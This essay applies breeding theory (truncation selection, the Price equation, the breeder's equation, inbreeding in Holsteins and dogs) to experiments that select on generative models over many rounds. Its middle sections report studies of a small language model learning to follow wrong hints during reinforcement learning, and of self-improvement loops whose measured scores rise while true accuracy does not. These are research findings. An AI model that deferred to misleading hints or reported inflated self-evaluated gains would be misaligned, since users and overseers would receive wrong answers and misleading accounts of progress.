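*An integrative genomic analysis of the Longshanks selection experiment for longer limbs* suggests that opposing selection may also explain plateaus in some mouse lines. Lines selected for voluntary wheel running or nest building stopped responding after 20 to 25 generations. The Longshanks mice came from a similar founding population, and their shinbones kept getting longer from one generation to the next through generation 17, with only 14 to 16 breeding pairs. Their estimated effective population size was 46, and they were still far from Robertson's limit.

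The plateau in the high-protein maize strain is harder to explain. Heller found no upward trend in the strain's yearly means from 1978 to 2017, although replicated trials had shown progress over roughly the first two decades of that period. Its seeds germinate well, and the variance among ears has not fallen. The more reliable of the new reverse-selected lines lost about 0.4 percentage points of protein per cycle, after adjusting for the decline in the forward-selected strain. That is twice the original strain's average gain before 1978, so the plateau cannot be due to a lack of genetic variance. Protein may be close to a physical ceiling, since it displaces starch in the kernel, or the remaining high-protein alleles may have harmful side effects that keep them from spreading.

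## Experiments that select on generative models over many rounds

The high-protein maize stopped improving while it still had plenty of genetic variance, so a breeder who looked only at yearly means would have misjudged how much variance remained. Experiments that select on generative models for several rounds are just as easy to misread. A model's outputs can become less varied or all shift together without narrowing, and its score can rise through chance in the scoring while the model stays the same. Three research groups have analysed such experiments with equations from genetics, and only one measured a loss of diversity.

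### Guidance strength as truncation selection

For *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning*, Youngseok Yoon and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion, a model that turns captions into pictures, on its own output for six rounds. They did this separately with four datasets: 1,008 Pokémon illustrations, 391 simple hand-drawn figures, 832 butterfly photographs and 1,000 photographs of celebrities. In each round, they trained a fresh copy of the original pretrained model on the previous round's pictures and used it to generate one new picture per caption.

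Yoon's group treated the guidance scale as a form of selection, without discarding any pictures. At each step of generating a picture, the model computes one correction with the caption and one without it, and the guidance scale multiplies the difference between them. A high value gives pictures that match the caption closely and vary less. At 7.5, a common choice, colours became saturated and repetitive patterns spread over the pictures. At 1.0, the pictures blurred until they lost all structure. Values in between (2.5 for the drawings, 1.5 for the photographs) slowed the decline.

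The trait in their genetic model is the amount of fine detail in a picture, measured as the power in its high spatial frequencies. As in breeding, its variance $\sigma_P^2$ is the sum of a genetic part, $\sigma_G^2$, and an environmental part, $\sigma_E^2$. Selection keeps a slice of the distribution whose variance is $c_2\sigma_P^2$, with $c_2$ below 1. The model assumes that this whole amount becomes the next round's genetic variance, so that

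$$\sigma_{P,t+1}^2 = c_2\,\sigma_{P,t}^2 + \sigma_E^2 \;\longrightarrow\; \frac{\sigma_E^2}{1-c_2}$$

The mean follows the breeder's equation. If $c_1$ is the selection intensity, the mean moves by $h^2c_1\sigma_P$ per round. Heritability settles at $c_2$, so the movement settles at

$$\Delta\mu = \frac{c_1c_2}{\sqrt{1-c_2}}\,\sigma_E$$

If the top 5% breed, $c_1$ is 2.06 and $c_2$ is 0.14. The variance then levels off at $1.16\,\sigma_E^2$, while the mean moves by $0.31\,\sigma_E$ every round indefinitely.

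The theorem therefore predicts that the mean drifts while the spread stays stable, whereas most theories of model collapse predict that the variance falls to zero. The predictions differ because the theorem assumes that $\sigma_E^2$ stays constant. Without fresh noise, the variance would shrink toward zero by the factor $c_2$ every round, and the mean would stop drifting.

In this model, the next round's genetic variance includes the selected pictures' noise, so $\sigma_E^2$ works more like a large supply of new mutations than like the effects of good feed, which calves don't inherit. If only the genetic part were passed on, and nothing like Mendelian sampling replaced the variance that selection removed, the genetic variance would fall towards zero and the mean would move more and more slowly.

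In the theorem, the mean moves by only the heritable fraction of the selected pictures' lead over the average. This conflicts with one possible defense of the assumption, which is that each round trains on whole pictures, including whatever the random starting noise contributed. If training passes on the noise's contribution too, the mean should move by the full lead.

Yoon's group compared the theory with the Pokémon pictures. They represented a guidance scale of 7.5 as selection of the top 5%, 1.0 as selection from the lower 30%, and 2.5 as a mild preference for more detail. The simulated means followed the measured ones closely over the six rounds. However, the group chose the cut-offs to match the guidance settings and set the environmental standard deviation to 0.25, although the original pictures had a standard deviation of only 0.056. With those values, heritability starts below 5%,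 and selecting the top 5% almost triples the genetic variance in the first round, the reverse of the Bulmer effect. The fit is decent evidence that the mean shifted, but it does not test the prediction about variance because the comparison uses only means.

The evidence for lost diversity in this experiment comes from recall, the share of the original pictures' distribution that the generated pictures still cover. Recall dropped markedly in all the experiments. The spread of the latent values, which the model decodes into pixels, narrowed at a guidance scale of 1.0 but widened at 7.5. Strong guidance therefore produced pictures that were more extreme but covered less of the original range. A theory about the mean and variance of one trait can't capture this combination.

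Yoon's group also proposed a remedy that they compare to mutation and softer selection. They removed the caption from a random 20% of training examples and lowered the guidance scale as each image was generated. On the Pokémon set, quality held up for twelve rounds, while the best fixed scale failed. The comparison with mutation is loose because the "mutation" term in their equations is extra noise that lowers heritability and so slows the response to selection, whereas real mutations add variance that selection can use.

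### The Price equation and a trait nobody rewarded

In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) used the Price equation (Price, 1970) to measure the correlated response of an unrewarded trait during reinforcement learning.

The derivation takes only a few lines. Let $P_t(y)$ be the probability of an output (together with its prompt) at training step $t$, and $s_t(y)$ the amount of some trait that it shows. The average level of the trait is $T_t = \mathbb{E}[s_t]$. Define $\omega(y) = P_{t+1}(y)/P_t(y)$, the factor by which one update changes the probability of an output. Averaged over the old distribution, $\omega$ is exactly 1, because the new probabilities also add up to one. Any average under the new distribution equals an average under the old one with each output weighted by $\omega$. Hence

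$$T_{t+1} = \mathbb{E}[\omega s_{t+1}] = \mathbb{E}[\omega s_t] + \mathbb{E}[\omega\,\Delta s]$$

where $\Delta s = s_{t+1}-s_t$. Subtracting $T_t$, and using the fact that $\omega$ averages 1, gives

$$\Delta T = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega, s_t) + \mathbb{E}[\omega\,\Delta s]$$

The covariance term measures the effect of selection. The transmission term measures how the trait value of the same output changes between versions of the model. It is zero for any trait that a reader could judge from the text, because a flattering answer is equally flattering whichever version wrote it. It can be nonzero for traits measured inside the network.

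Soubki and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small language model, using multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each prompt included a hint, which was one of the options presented as another person's suggestion. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct, and the researchers varied how often the hint was right. Training ran for 100 updates, each with 16 new questions and eight answers per question.

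The model answered 512 further questions twice, with a different wrong hint each time. The trait measured was deference to hints, defined as how much more often the model picks a wrong option when the hint points to that option.

| Hints that were correct in training | Runs that ended up following almost every wrong hint |
|---|---|
| No hints | 0 of 3 |
| 10% | 0 of 3 |
| 25% | 0 of 3 |
| 50% | 1 of 3 |
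| 75% | 2 of 3 |
| 90% | 2 of 3 |

With four options, a hint that is right 25% of the time is no better than a guess. A more accurate hint gives a model that is still bad at arithmetic an easy way to earn reward. Following the hint is a poor strategy in the long run, since the models trained without hints learned to answer 99% of the questions correctly. Some runs may have become stuck because all eight answers to a question followed the hint and earned the same reward, so the update had no difference in reward to select on. Runs with identical settings ended at opposite extremes, which suggests that chance early in training also mattered, as it does when a small herd happens to fix an inferior allele.

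Averaged over the runs in each condition, the sum of the estimated covariances came within 0.016 of the measured change in the trait. This agreement is expected because the Price equation is an identity, so the two should differ only through sampling error. The experiment does show that a manageable number of sampled answers is enough to estimate the covariance. Soubki and colleagues describe the equation as a way to account for changes between checkpoints, not as a forecast.

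They repeated the exercise with 15 internal features of a larger Qwen model over 20 updates on school mathematics. They kept the transmission term at zero by training only the layers above the one they measured. Estimated and actual changes correlated at 0.98. Features that were initially more active in rewarded answers generally became stronger, but most of this increase happened within about five updates, while accuracy kept improving. The initial correlation between a feature's activity and reward therefore indicated the direction of the feature's change but not its size.

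Both experiments show shifted means, and neither measured how varied the answers were. The same algebra would give the change in variance for a trait whose scores stay fixed:

$$\Delta\mathrm{Var}(s) = \mathrm{Cov}\big(\omega,(s-T_t)^2\big) - (\Delta T)^2$$

For a yes-or-no trait, the mean determines the variance. A model that copies the hint every time has no variation in that trait, even if the wording of its answers varies widely.

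### Why a noisy score acts like low heritability

A reward model always gives the same output the same score, but many newer systems select on a score estimated from a small sample. They propose a change to their own instructions or code, try it on a set of test questions and keep it if the score improves. Hu and Tang (2026) applied the breeder's equation to this step in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*.

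Like a cow's milk yield, the score of a rewritten instruction is partly luck, because the test questions may happen to suit it. The best scorer is probably good and probably lucky, but only the quality carries over to new questions. The share of the best candidate's measured lead over the other candidates that is real equals

$$h^2 = \frac{\sigma_\Delta^2}{\sigma_\Delta^2 + v/n}$$

where $\sigma_\Delta^2$ is the variance of true quality among the candidates, $v$ is the noise from a single question and $n$ is the number of questions.

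Suppose true quality has a standard deviation of 4 percentage points and $v$ is 0.05, a plausible value for these tasks. With 16 questions, $h^2$ is 0.34. The best of four rewrites then leads the average by 7.1 points on the test, but only 2.4 of those points reflect a difference in true quality. With 256 questions, $h^2$ is 0.89, and 3.9 of a measured 4.4 points do. More questions help because averaging reduces noise, which is also why breeders prefer the average of many records to a single one.

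Hu and Tang had Qwen models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters rewrite their own instructions for 20 generations, with four rewrites per generation. The tasks were sorting questions by type, sorting bank customers' queries and solving school mathematics problems. A separate set of 600 questions, which never influenced selection, was used to measure true accuracy. When selection used 16 test questions, the winner's true lead was 1% to 51% of its measured lead, depending on the setting.

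The main study followed a design fixed in advance, with eight runs per setting. The final score overstated true accuracy by 13 to 20 points with 16 test questions and by 1 to 5 points with 256. On the bank queries, the loops with 16 questions raised their own score by 12.5 points while true accuracy fell by 0.6 points, which is indistinguishable from no change.

A stronger model that started from a good instruction showed the same pattern, and so did GEPA, a published system for improving prompts:

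| System and task | Test questions | Gain on the test | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, question types | 16 | 12.5 | −2.2 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, question types | 256 | 5.4 | 4.3 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, bank queries | 16 | 14.1 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, bank queries | 256 | 3.3 | 1.8 |
| GEPA, question types | 16 | 38.8 | 19.2 |
| GEPA, bank queries | 16 | 18.8 | 1.2 |
| GEPA, school mathematics | 16 | 6.2 | −0.9 |

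The analogy with heritability is exact only while the test questions are new. A breeder takes fresh records on each generation of calves, but these loops reuse the same questions. An instruction that won partly by luck keeps its inflated score, and every later rewrite has to beat that score. Hu and Tang suspect that this makes the loops more conservative, although they could not isolate the effect. In the one setting where they tried drawing new questions each generation, the final result did not improve.

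More accurate scoring should also produce more real progress, as it does in breeding, but the evidence is mixed. Going from 16 to 256 test questions raised the true gain on question types from 13.7 to 24.2 points for the smaller model and from 14.0 to 20.4 for the larger. In mathematics, no version gained more than about 3 points. Stricter rules for accepting a rewrite did no better overall than keeping the top scorer. Scoring the first and latest instructions on 64 unused questions at the end removed the average bias, although a single estimate was still off by about 6 points.

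These loops provide little evidence about lost variance because they keep one instruction at a time, and all the variation in the next generation comes from rewriting it. After the first generation, only 4% to 39% of rewrites were improvements. Progress stalled mainly because good new variants were rare, much as progress in an inbred line depends on new useful mutations.

Selection can also fail when the score is accurate, if offspring do not resemble their parents. *Dictionaries, Not Darwin* (2026) examined a system in which a language model proposes equations to fit scientific data, using its best earlier proposals as parents for new ones. The median error was 0.045 when the model saw the parents and 0.049 when it made the same number of proposals without them, and both versions solved 16 problems. When the model was prompted to combine the best parts of several parents, the error rose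 to 0.200. Choosing good parents hardly mattered here, and the apparent benefit of evolution came mostly from making many attempts.

### Diversity measured round by round

Fewer experiments measure diversity itself over successive rounds of preference tuning. In *DIVE*, Qin, Liu and Liu (2025) tuned the language model Mistral-7B with up to six rounds of direct preference optimisation on two sets of mathematics problems. In each round, the model wrote 10 or 50 solutions per problem, and training favoured correct solutions over incorrect ones. Diversity fell throughout, while accuracy rose by 10 to 12 points on the easier set and by 2 to 4 on the harder one, usually peaking between the fourth and sixth rounds.

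Diversity fell more with 50 solutions per problem than with 10. In the best round on each set, the mean embedding distance between correct solutions was 0.106 with 50 and 0.111 with 10 on the easier set, and 0.228 and 0.247 on the harder set. With 50 solutions, more problems have both a correct and an incorrect one, so the model probably trained on more pairs in each round, which may explain the larger fall.

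This loss of variance was limited. The model had fewer ways of solving a problem but could still solve about as many problems. Pass@50, the share of problems solved at least once in 50 attempts, stayed about the same from round to round, at roughly 98% on the easier set. Qin and colleagues conclude that training mainly helped the model reach good solutions in fewer attempts.

*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which a model's behavior shifted without a loss of diversity. The researchers first gave a small Qwen model a slight tendency, such as superstitious optimism. In every later round, they used training pairs that marked the latest model's answers as preferred and the original model's as rejected, to imitate users who always prefer the newest version. With at least 80 pairs per round, the optimism grew in every run.

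Roe and colleagues measured diversity by the branching factor, the exponential of the average entropy per token, which is roughly the number of plausible next words. At first, it increased in every run in which the selected trait increased. In three of these runs, all with weak penalties for moving away from the previous model, it then dropped sharply after the second or third round, and the text became much less coherent. So selection can change the mean of a trait a lot before diversity falls, at least at the level of words.

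However, word-level measures can miss a loss of diversity in ideas. *REI* (2026) trained models to generate ideas and sorted their proposals into categories during reinforcement learning. The proposals drifted towards a single category while the measured diversity of wording fell only slightly, and just one of the seven training methods resisted the drift. Ruling out the same drift in Roe's runs would require a measure of meaning.

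When Roe and colleagues restarted from the original model in each round, the trait mostly stopped growing. But restarting doesn't always prevent degradation. Stable Diffusion started afresh in every round of Yoon's experiment and still degraded. *Break Step* (2026) found that language models lost lexical diversity over several generations, even though each generation fine-tuned a fresh copy of the base model on the 2,100 of 4,200 texts that passed a quality filter. The speed of the loss varied a lot between model families. The outcome probably depends on how completely one round of training copies the last round's outputs. Roe's rounds were short, with at most a few hundred pairs, whereas Yoon's group went through their pictures a hundred times.

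Experiments without a preference signal help show how much of the narrowing is due to selection. Liu (2026), in *Self-Training Doesn't Flatten Language*, trained five small models on their own unfiltered text and compared eleven generations of output. In GPT-2, the smallest, perplexity on its own text fell from 41.2 to 13.1, so the text became far more predictable to the model that generated it. Question marks became 92% rarer and passive constructions 56% rarer, but connectives such as "however" and "moreover" became 126% more common, and the variety of words within a passage rose by 10%.

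Self-training has no reward, but calling it "drift" for that reason is too simple. Genetic drift alone would not favour the same features in model after model, yet Liu found a broadly similar pattern in all five models. The sampling settings may partly explain this, because they excluded unlikely words in every generation and so selected for typical text without anyone judging it. However, Liu reports that the pattern also appears with other settings, including plain sampling, so there must be another cause as well.

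*Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* allows a cleaner comparison because it uses a much simpler model, a program that predicts each word from the two before it. The paper describes ten generations of this program, starting from Arthur Conan Doyle's fiction. Unfiltered copying gradually removed rare phrases and left the text more generic. A filter that rejected words leading to dead ends kept familiar phrases available to the program for longer but made the text more repetitive.

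The number of models in a loop also matters. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) divided a fixed amount of training text among 1 to 16 models, which then trained on their pooled output for ten rounds. A single model did best at the start, but four did best over all ten rounds, and the best number kept rising in longer experiments. These results measure how well the models predicted text, so they are indirect evidence about variety, but the pattern resembles a breeder's choice between few parents for quick gains and many parents for later ones.

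Repeated rounds do not always reduce variety. In *From Blind Spots to Gains* (2026), a model that handles text and images went through three rounds of training on newly generated questions. The mean embedding distance between questions was 0.846, 0.866 and 0.85 in successive rounds, compared with 0.764 for the base. These figures measure variety in the training questions, and the model's answers could still have narrowed. The system also searched for and edited new images in every round, so it was not a closed population.

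## What breeding records show in dairy cattle, dogs, poultry and crops

Breeding records cover millions of animals and plants, far more than any selection experiment. But they almost never include an unselected control line, so it is easier to measure the loss of diversity from them than to determine its cause. The best-recorded case is the Holstein, the black-and-white cow that is the world's most common dairy breed.

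### How Holstein breeders choose bulls

A bull gives no milk, so breeders long judged bulls by their daughters. In a progeny test, they mate a young bull to cows in many herds, wait until his daughters are milking, and compare the daughters with other cows in the same herds. With $n$ tested daughters, the accuracy of the test, meaning the correlation between the bull's estimated and true breeding values, is

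$$r = \sqrt{\frac{n}{n+k}}, \qquad k = \frac{4-h^2}{h^2}$$

With records from 100 daughters, the accuracy of a bull's estimated breeding value is 0.94 when heritability is 0.3, which is typical of milk yield. The accuracy falls to 0.71 when heritability is 0.04, a common value for fertility.

Artificial insemination made each choice of bull matter more, because frozen semen can be shipped anywhere and one bull can father tens of thousands of cows. In *How genomics transformed intensive dairy genetic improvement*, Cole counts it as the second of three revolutions in dairy breeding, after national milk recording and before genomic selection, which ranks young animals by their DNA.

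For genomic selection, geneticists start with animals whose breeding values they know well, such as bulls with many tested daughters. They read tens of thousands of DNA markers in each animal and estimate how much each marker raises or lowers a trait. Adding up these effects for a newborn calf gives an estimated breeding value before the calf has any offspring. The first official US evaluations of this kind came out in January 2009, according to *Genomic selection in United States dairy cattle*. CDCB, the council that calculates breeding values for US dairy cattle, says a DNA-tested bull is available at one year old, compared with four to five years for a bull tested through his offspring. By 2021, 71% of inseminations in US dairy herds used bulls with no milking daughters (CDCB's *The Effect of Genomics*).

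The saving in time matters because breeders care about gain per year, which is

$$\Delta G = \frac{i\,r\,\sigma_A}{L}$$

Here $i$ is the selection intensity, $\sigma_A$ is the standard deviation of breeding values, and $L$ is the generation interval, the average age of the parents when their offspring are born. With an accuracy of 0.94 and an interval of six years, the gain is $0.16\,i\sigma_A$ per year. A DNA test with an accuracy of 0.75 that shortens the interval to three years raises the gain by about 60%, to $0.25\,i\sigma_A$ per year.

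Cole reports that the rate of gain in protein yield has almost doubled in US Holstein bulls and the rate for fat yield has risen by about half. *The impact of genomic selection on genetic diversity and genetic gain* (Doublet, Croiseau and colleagues, 2019) found that in France yearly gain rose by 33% in Holstein bulls, 50% in Montbéliarde and 71% in Normande, while generation intervals fell by roughly half.

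Inbreeding per year also depends on the generation interval. If each generation adds one percentage point of inbreeding, a six-year interval adds 0.17 points a year and a three-year interval adds 0.33. Genomic selection can double the yearly rate by halving the interval, even if breeders are as careful as before about mating relatives.

In principle, DNA tests could also slow inbreeding per generation. Before a young bull has daughters, his pedigree gives him and his full brothers the same estimated genetic merit, so selection on pedigree tends to pick whole families. DNA tests show which brother inherited the better gene copies, so a breeder can select only him. But breeders can also use the tests to select more strictly. The best bulls mostly come from the same families, and Chad Dechow, a geneticist at Penn State University, says in Dairy Herd Management's *Holstein Inbreeding Reaching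 Moderate to High Levels* that farmers find it hard to use a good bull whose index is $50 below the best.

### The rate of loss in Holsteins

A DNA database of Italian Holsteins, with 88,068 markers, allows a direct comparison of the periods before and after genomic selection:

| Year | Average heterozygosity | Yearly loss since the previous date, as a share of what was left |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 0.3620 | |
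| 2010 | 0.3558 | 0.09% |
| 2024 | 0.3191 | 0.78% |

The breed lost less than 2% of its heterozygosity in the first twenty years and 10% in the next fourteen. The FAO recommends keeping the rise in inbreeding below 1% per generation, a limit that corresponds to an effective population size of 50. If Italian generations averaged five years before 2010 and three years afterwards, as in North America, the loss per generation rose from 0.4% to 2.3%, and the effective size fell from about 115 to about 22.

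Heterozygosity has declined in a nearly straight line since 2010. At 0.78% a year, about a third of today's level would remain after 130 years. Extending the straight line to zero at that date overstates the loss, because drift removes a fraction of the remaining variation rather than a fixed amount. The contrast between the two periods may be somewhat too large, because designers of DNA chips chose markers that varied in the cattle of the 2000s, and such markers can understate earlier losses.

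Figures from the United States are similar for the most recent parents. Lozada-Soto, Maltecca and colleagues, in *Current state of inbreeding, genetic diversity, and selection history*, used records on almost 4.2 million animals of five breeds. Inbreeding sped up significantly in Holsteins and Jerseys after genomic selection, but the three smaller breeds showed no clear trend. The last column converts their effective sizes into inbreeding per generation with the formula $1/(2N_e)$:

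| Group | Effective population size | Inbreeding per generation |
|---|---|---|
| Holstein sires | 14–29 | 1.7–3.6% |
| Holstein dams | 20–55 | 0.9–2.5% |
| Jersey sires | 35–74 | 0.7–1.4% |
| Jersey dams | 102–276 | 0.2–0.5% |

By these estimates, Holstein sires exceed the guideline by a factor of two to four. Pedigrees of ordinary cows look much less concerning. VanRaden's *Genomic Tools to Improve Progress and Preserve Variation for Future Generations* reports that the average inbreeding of US Holstein cows rose from 4.6% in 2000 to 5.6% in 2009 and 6.6% in 2015. The latest rate of increase, 0.17 percentage points a year, was barely above the 0.16 recorded from 1985 to 2000. With three-year generations, that is about 0.5% per generation, well within the guideline.

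Timing explains part of this gap, since VanRaden's series stops in 2015 and ordinary cows lag behind the young bulls that father the next generation. *Holstein Inbreeding Reaching Moderate to High Levels* reports that 82% of calves born in 2018 had inbreeding coefficients between 6.25% and 12.5%. The expected coefficient for the offspring of first cousins is 6.25%.

Estimates of inbreeding also depend on the method. A pedigree gives the inbreeding expected for genes that selection does not affect, while DNA measurements also capture regions where selection is making animals alike, as *Opportunities of Genomics for the Use of Semen Cryo-Conserved in Gene Banks* explains. *Inbreeding and runs of homozygosity before and after genomic selection* reports that inbreeding in North American Holsteins, measured from long stretches of matching DNA, rose from 12% in 2011 to 15% in 2016. That is 0.6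 percentage points a year, more than three times VanRaden's pedigree rate.

Estimates of the level of inbreeding differ between methods even more than estimates of its rate. In *Genomic characterization of autozygosity and recent inbreeding trends*, Lozada-Soto, Tiezzi and colleagues (2022) put the average US Holstein at 8% by pedigree and 22% by a marker-based measure, which also counts DNA matches that predate any pedigree. Gaps in a pedigree widen the difference. In *Comparison of pedigree-based (FPED) and genomic inbreeding (FROH) in Croatian Holstein cattle*, Raguž, Kuzmanović and colleagues (2026) found an average of 1.4% by pedigree and 9.1% by DNA on one Croatian farm. The farm's records covered only about 2.3 complete generations on average.

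US breeders have tried to allow for relatedness by correcting each bull's evaluation for the inbreeding expected in his future calves. The correction compares the bull with a reference population that changes every five years. CDCB's *What Role Does Inbreeding Play in Genetic Base Changes?* gives the example of a bull called Supersire, whose expected future inbreeding rose from 13.5% to 13.6% in one update, while the reference figure rose from 7.5% to 9.4% because the younger animals were more closely related to one another. His excess over the reference population therefore shrank from 6.0 to 4.2 percentage points, although he had not become any less related to the breed. Because the reference population changes, the correction can help rank bulls within one year but cannot show how much diversity the whole breed has lost.

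### Similar selection, different rates

If genomic selection alone set the rate of inbreeding, Holstein populations that adopted it at about the same time should have changed in similar ways. VikingGenetics' *Nordic Holstein population with lower inbreeding* (2021) gives the average yearly rise in the inbreeding of females, in percentage points, for nine countries:

| Country | 1990s | 2000s | 2010s | Change from the 1990s to the 2010s |
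|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.20 | +0.11 |
| Italy | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.26 | +0.08 |
| United States | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.26 | +0.07 |
| Canada | 0.26 | 0.08 | 0.25 | −0.01 |
| Germany | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.15 | −0.01 |
| Netherlands | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.16 | −0.01 |
| France | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.16 | −0.04 |
| Sweden | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| Denmark | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.10 | −0.08 |

In six of the nine countries, inbreeding rose more slowly in the 2010s than in the 1990s, before genomic selection existed. VikingGenetics, a Nordic breeding company, compares the 2010s with the 2000s and points out that inbreeding sped up in most countries but not in its own. Inbreeding rose unusually slowly in most of these populations in the 2000s, so a comparison with that decade alone exaggerates the effect of genomic selection.

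The Nordic countries still show that fast genetic gain can occur with a steady rate of inbreeding. In the 2010s, inbreeding rates in Denmark and Sweden were less than half those in Italy and the United States. The company credits its choice of bulls, perhaps rightly, but Finland's rate was twice Denmark's under the same company. Some countries may also have more complete pedigrees than others, which could affect the rates in the table.

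Results in other breeds are also mixed. Wageningen University & Research's *Impact of genomic selection on genetic diversity in 5 local cattle breeds* (2026) covers one Dutch, one Norwegian and three French breeds. After genomic selection began, inbreeding sped up in Meuse Rhine Yssel and Tarentaise and slowed down in Norwegian Red, Abondance and Vosgienne. These changes often did not coincide with the introduction of DNA tests. Norwegian Red breeders use optimum contribution selection, which limits each family's genetic contribution. The ten most-used sires also had more equal numbers of offspring than before, as expected if breeders used DNA to screen more young bulls.

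Lozada-Soto, Maltecca and colleagues (2021) found in *Trends in genetic diversity and the effect of inbreeding* that inbreeding did not speed up in American Angus beef cattle either. Genomic selection lets a breeder reduce a population's genetic diversity faster, and how much faster depends largely on how many families the breeder keeps.

### What inbreeding costs a dairy herd

Ablondi, Summer and colleagues (2023) compared 27,735 Italian Holsteins in *The role of inbreeding depression on productive performance*. Each additional percentage point of inbreeding was associated with a loss of 44 kg of milk per lactation when inbreeding was measured by pedigree and 61 kg when measured by DNA, or about half a percent of the average cow's 10,836 kg. The most inbred 5% of cows by DNA gave 561 kg less than the least inbred 5%.

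Inbred cows also leave the herd sooner. In records on more than 650,000 Italian cows, 29% of those that calved once calved a fourth time. Each additional percentage point of pedigree inbreeding lowered the chance of staying in the herd by 0.06 to 0.44 percentage points, depending on the period and the statistical model. In both sets of cows, the harm came mainly from long matching stretches of DNA, which indicate a recent common ancestor. Selection has had more time to remove harmful variants from older, shorter stretches.

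Selection has so far raised milk yield by more than inbreeding has lowered it. Farmers therefore see yields rise steadily, and can detect the loss from inbreeding only by comparing the results of related and unrelated matings.

### Two male lines and one lethal gene

A bull passes his Y chromosome only to his sons, so a breed's male lines are easy to count. *A limited number of Y chromosome lineages is present* (2015) traced the male lines of 62,897 North American Holstein bulls born between 1950 and 2013. All the bulls then in use for artificial insemination descended from two males born in 1880, through three bulls of the 1960s. In the 2010s, 51.06% of bulls descended from Round Oak Rag Apple Elevation, 48.78% from Pawnee Farm Arlinda Chief and 0.16% from Penstate Ivanhoe Star.

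The loss of male lines is probably less serious than it sounds. Male lines die out by chance in any population, as surnames do, and the Y chromosome is a small part of the genome. A bull whose male line has ended can still have many descendants through his daughters. Hoard's Dairyman's *Three “young” bulls* makes this point and questions whether the shortage of male lines is a real problem for milk producers. It also explains that the Ivanhoe line nearly disappeared because two of its leading bulls carried two lethal genetic defects, and breeding companies culled many of their male descendants to eliminate the defects.

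Chief's line also carried a lethal defect, but nobody knew about it for almost half a century. Chief, born in 1962, had more than 16,000 daughters and half a million granddaughters, and he contributed about 14% of the breed's genes. One of his copies of the gene APAF1, which helps the body remove unwanted cells, had a mutation that cuts off more than half of the protein. Embryos with two mutated copies die, mostly between two and seven months of pregnancy.

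Because one normal copy is enough, carriers look healthy, and natural selection against a rare defect of this kind is very weak. In the 1980s and 1990s, even when 8% of cows were carriers, a carrier bull lost only 2% of his calves to it. Farmers saw a few more failed pregnancies with no obvious cause. Geneticists found the defect from the absence of animals with two faulty copies. Tests on 246,773 Holsteins identified 5,299 carriers and no such animals, although random mating would have produced about 28.

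The researchers who identified the mutation estimated that it killed 525,000 calves worldwide over 35 years, at a cost of about $420 million. They valued the extra milk from Chief's genes at $30 billion. By these estimates, using Chief was far better than using an average bull of his time. But if breeders had divided the same matings among several bulls nearly as good, they would have kept much of the extra milk and spread far fewer copies of any one bull's defects.

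The share of carriers had fallen to about 3% by 2010, before geneticists found the defect. Selection against the defect and for better fertility lowered the share to 2% by 2015. A DNA test now lets a breeder keep using a carrier's better genes and avoid mating him to another carrier.

### The fall and recovery of fertility

Holstein fertility declined mainly because breeders selected for milk yield, and higher-yielding cows are genetically somewhat less fertile. Ag Proud's *Genetic tools have reversed cow fertility decline*, by a CDCB geneticist, recounts that the US selection index concentrated on production until 1994 and that pregnancy rates fell as milk yields rose. That year the index added the length of a cow's productive life, which indirectly favours fertile cows because infertile ones leave the herd. The fall in pregnancy rates slowed in the mid-1990s, and rates began to rise in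 the early 2000s.

Fertility itself entered the index in August 2003, as a trait called daughter pregnancy rate. *Fertility and calving ease in Net Merit* (VanRaden and Seykora, 2003) gave it 7% of the total emphasis. This change came too late to have started the recovery in fertility, though it often gets the credit. Calves from matings based on the new index were born in 2004 at the earliest and began milking around 2006. The new index also ranked recent bulls almost exactly as the old one had, with a correlation of 0.98. Better management and selection for longer life are more likely explanations, and direct selection on fertility then helped the recovery continue. Between 2010 and 2020, the average number of inseminations per pregnancy fell from 2.5 to 2.0.

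Farms also changed feeding, housing and the timing of insemination during those years, and the records are not enough to fully separate these effects from genetics. However, Ag Proud reports that the genetic trends are now favourable for both milk and fertility. Selection for milk had lowered cows' average fertility without using up the genetic variation in it, so changing the breeding goal was enough to reverse the decline.

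The weight on daughter pregnancy rate has since fallen to 2.1% of the main US index, according to CDCB (2026), as other health and fertility traits have been added. The weight is 5.6% in an index for grazing herds, where cows need to calve in the right season.

A selection index protects only the traits it includes. Misztal and Lourenco, in *Positive and Negative Impacts of Genomic Selection*, list problems that the industry has informally reported since genomic selection began, including shorter teats, more calf deaths and greater sensitivity to heat in dairy cattle. They describe selection as an optimisation in which unselected traits get worse if they conflict with the goal, while better housing and care hide part of the damage. These reports are weak evidence that genomic selection caused any particular problem, but faster selection would produce such changes before breeders could notice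 them.

### Dogs

Dog breeders mostly select for looks. A kennel club publishes a breed standard, a written description of the ideal dog, and show judges decide which dogs come closest to it. Most breeds also have a closed studbook, so the club registers a puppy only if both parents belong to the breed, and new alleles can arise only by mutation. A champion male may father hundreds of puppies while most males father none, so the effective population size can be tiny even in a popular breed.

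In 2008 Federico Calboli and colleagues used the registration records of the UK Kennel Club to follow ten breeds over about eight generations. They estimated effective population sizes between 40 and 80 for all but two. They also calculated that within six generations, seven of the ten breeds lost more than 90% of the gene variants that only one founding dog had carried.

Chance alone would have caused most of this loss of unique variants, though heavy use of a few sires made it worse. In a population of constant size that mates at random, without selection, about 76% of the founders' individual gene copies leave no descendants after six generations. Heterozygosity declines much more slowly. A breed with an effective size of 40 to 80 loses only 4% to 7% of it over the same six generations, so rare variants disappear long before the average difference between two dogs changes much.

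Pedigree records began long after most dog breeds were founded, so they miss the earliest losses of diversity, which DNA measurements include. Danika Bannasch and colleagues reported in 2021 that average inbreeding across 227 breeds, measured from DNA, was about 25%, the level expected in the puppies of a brother and sister whose own parents were unrelated. Breeds with more inbreeding also tended to need more veterinary care. Flat-faced breeds needed more care too, partly because judges applying the breed standard rewarded a skull shape that can make breathing difficult even in dogs with unrelated parents.

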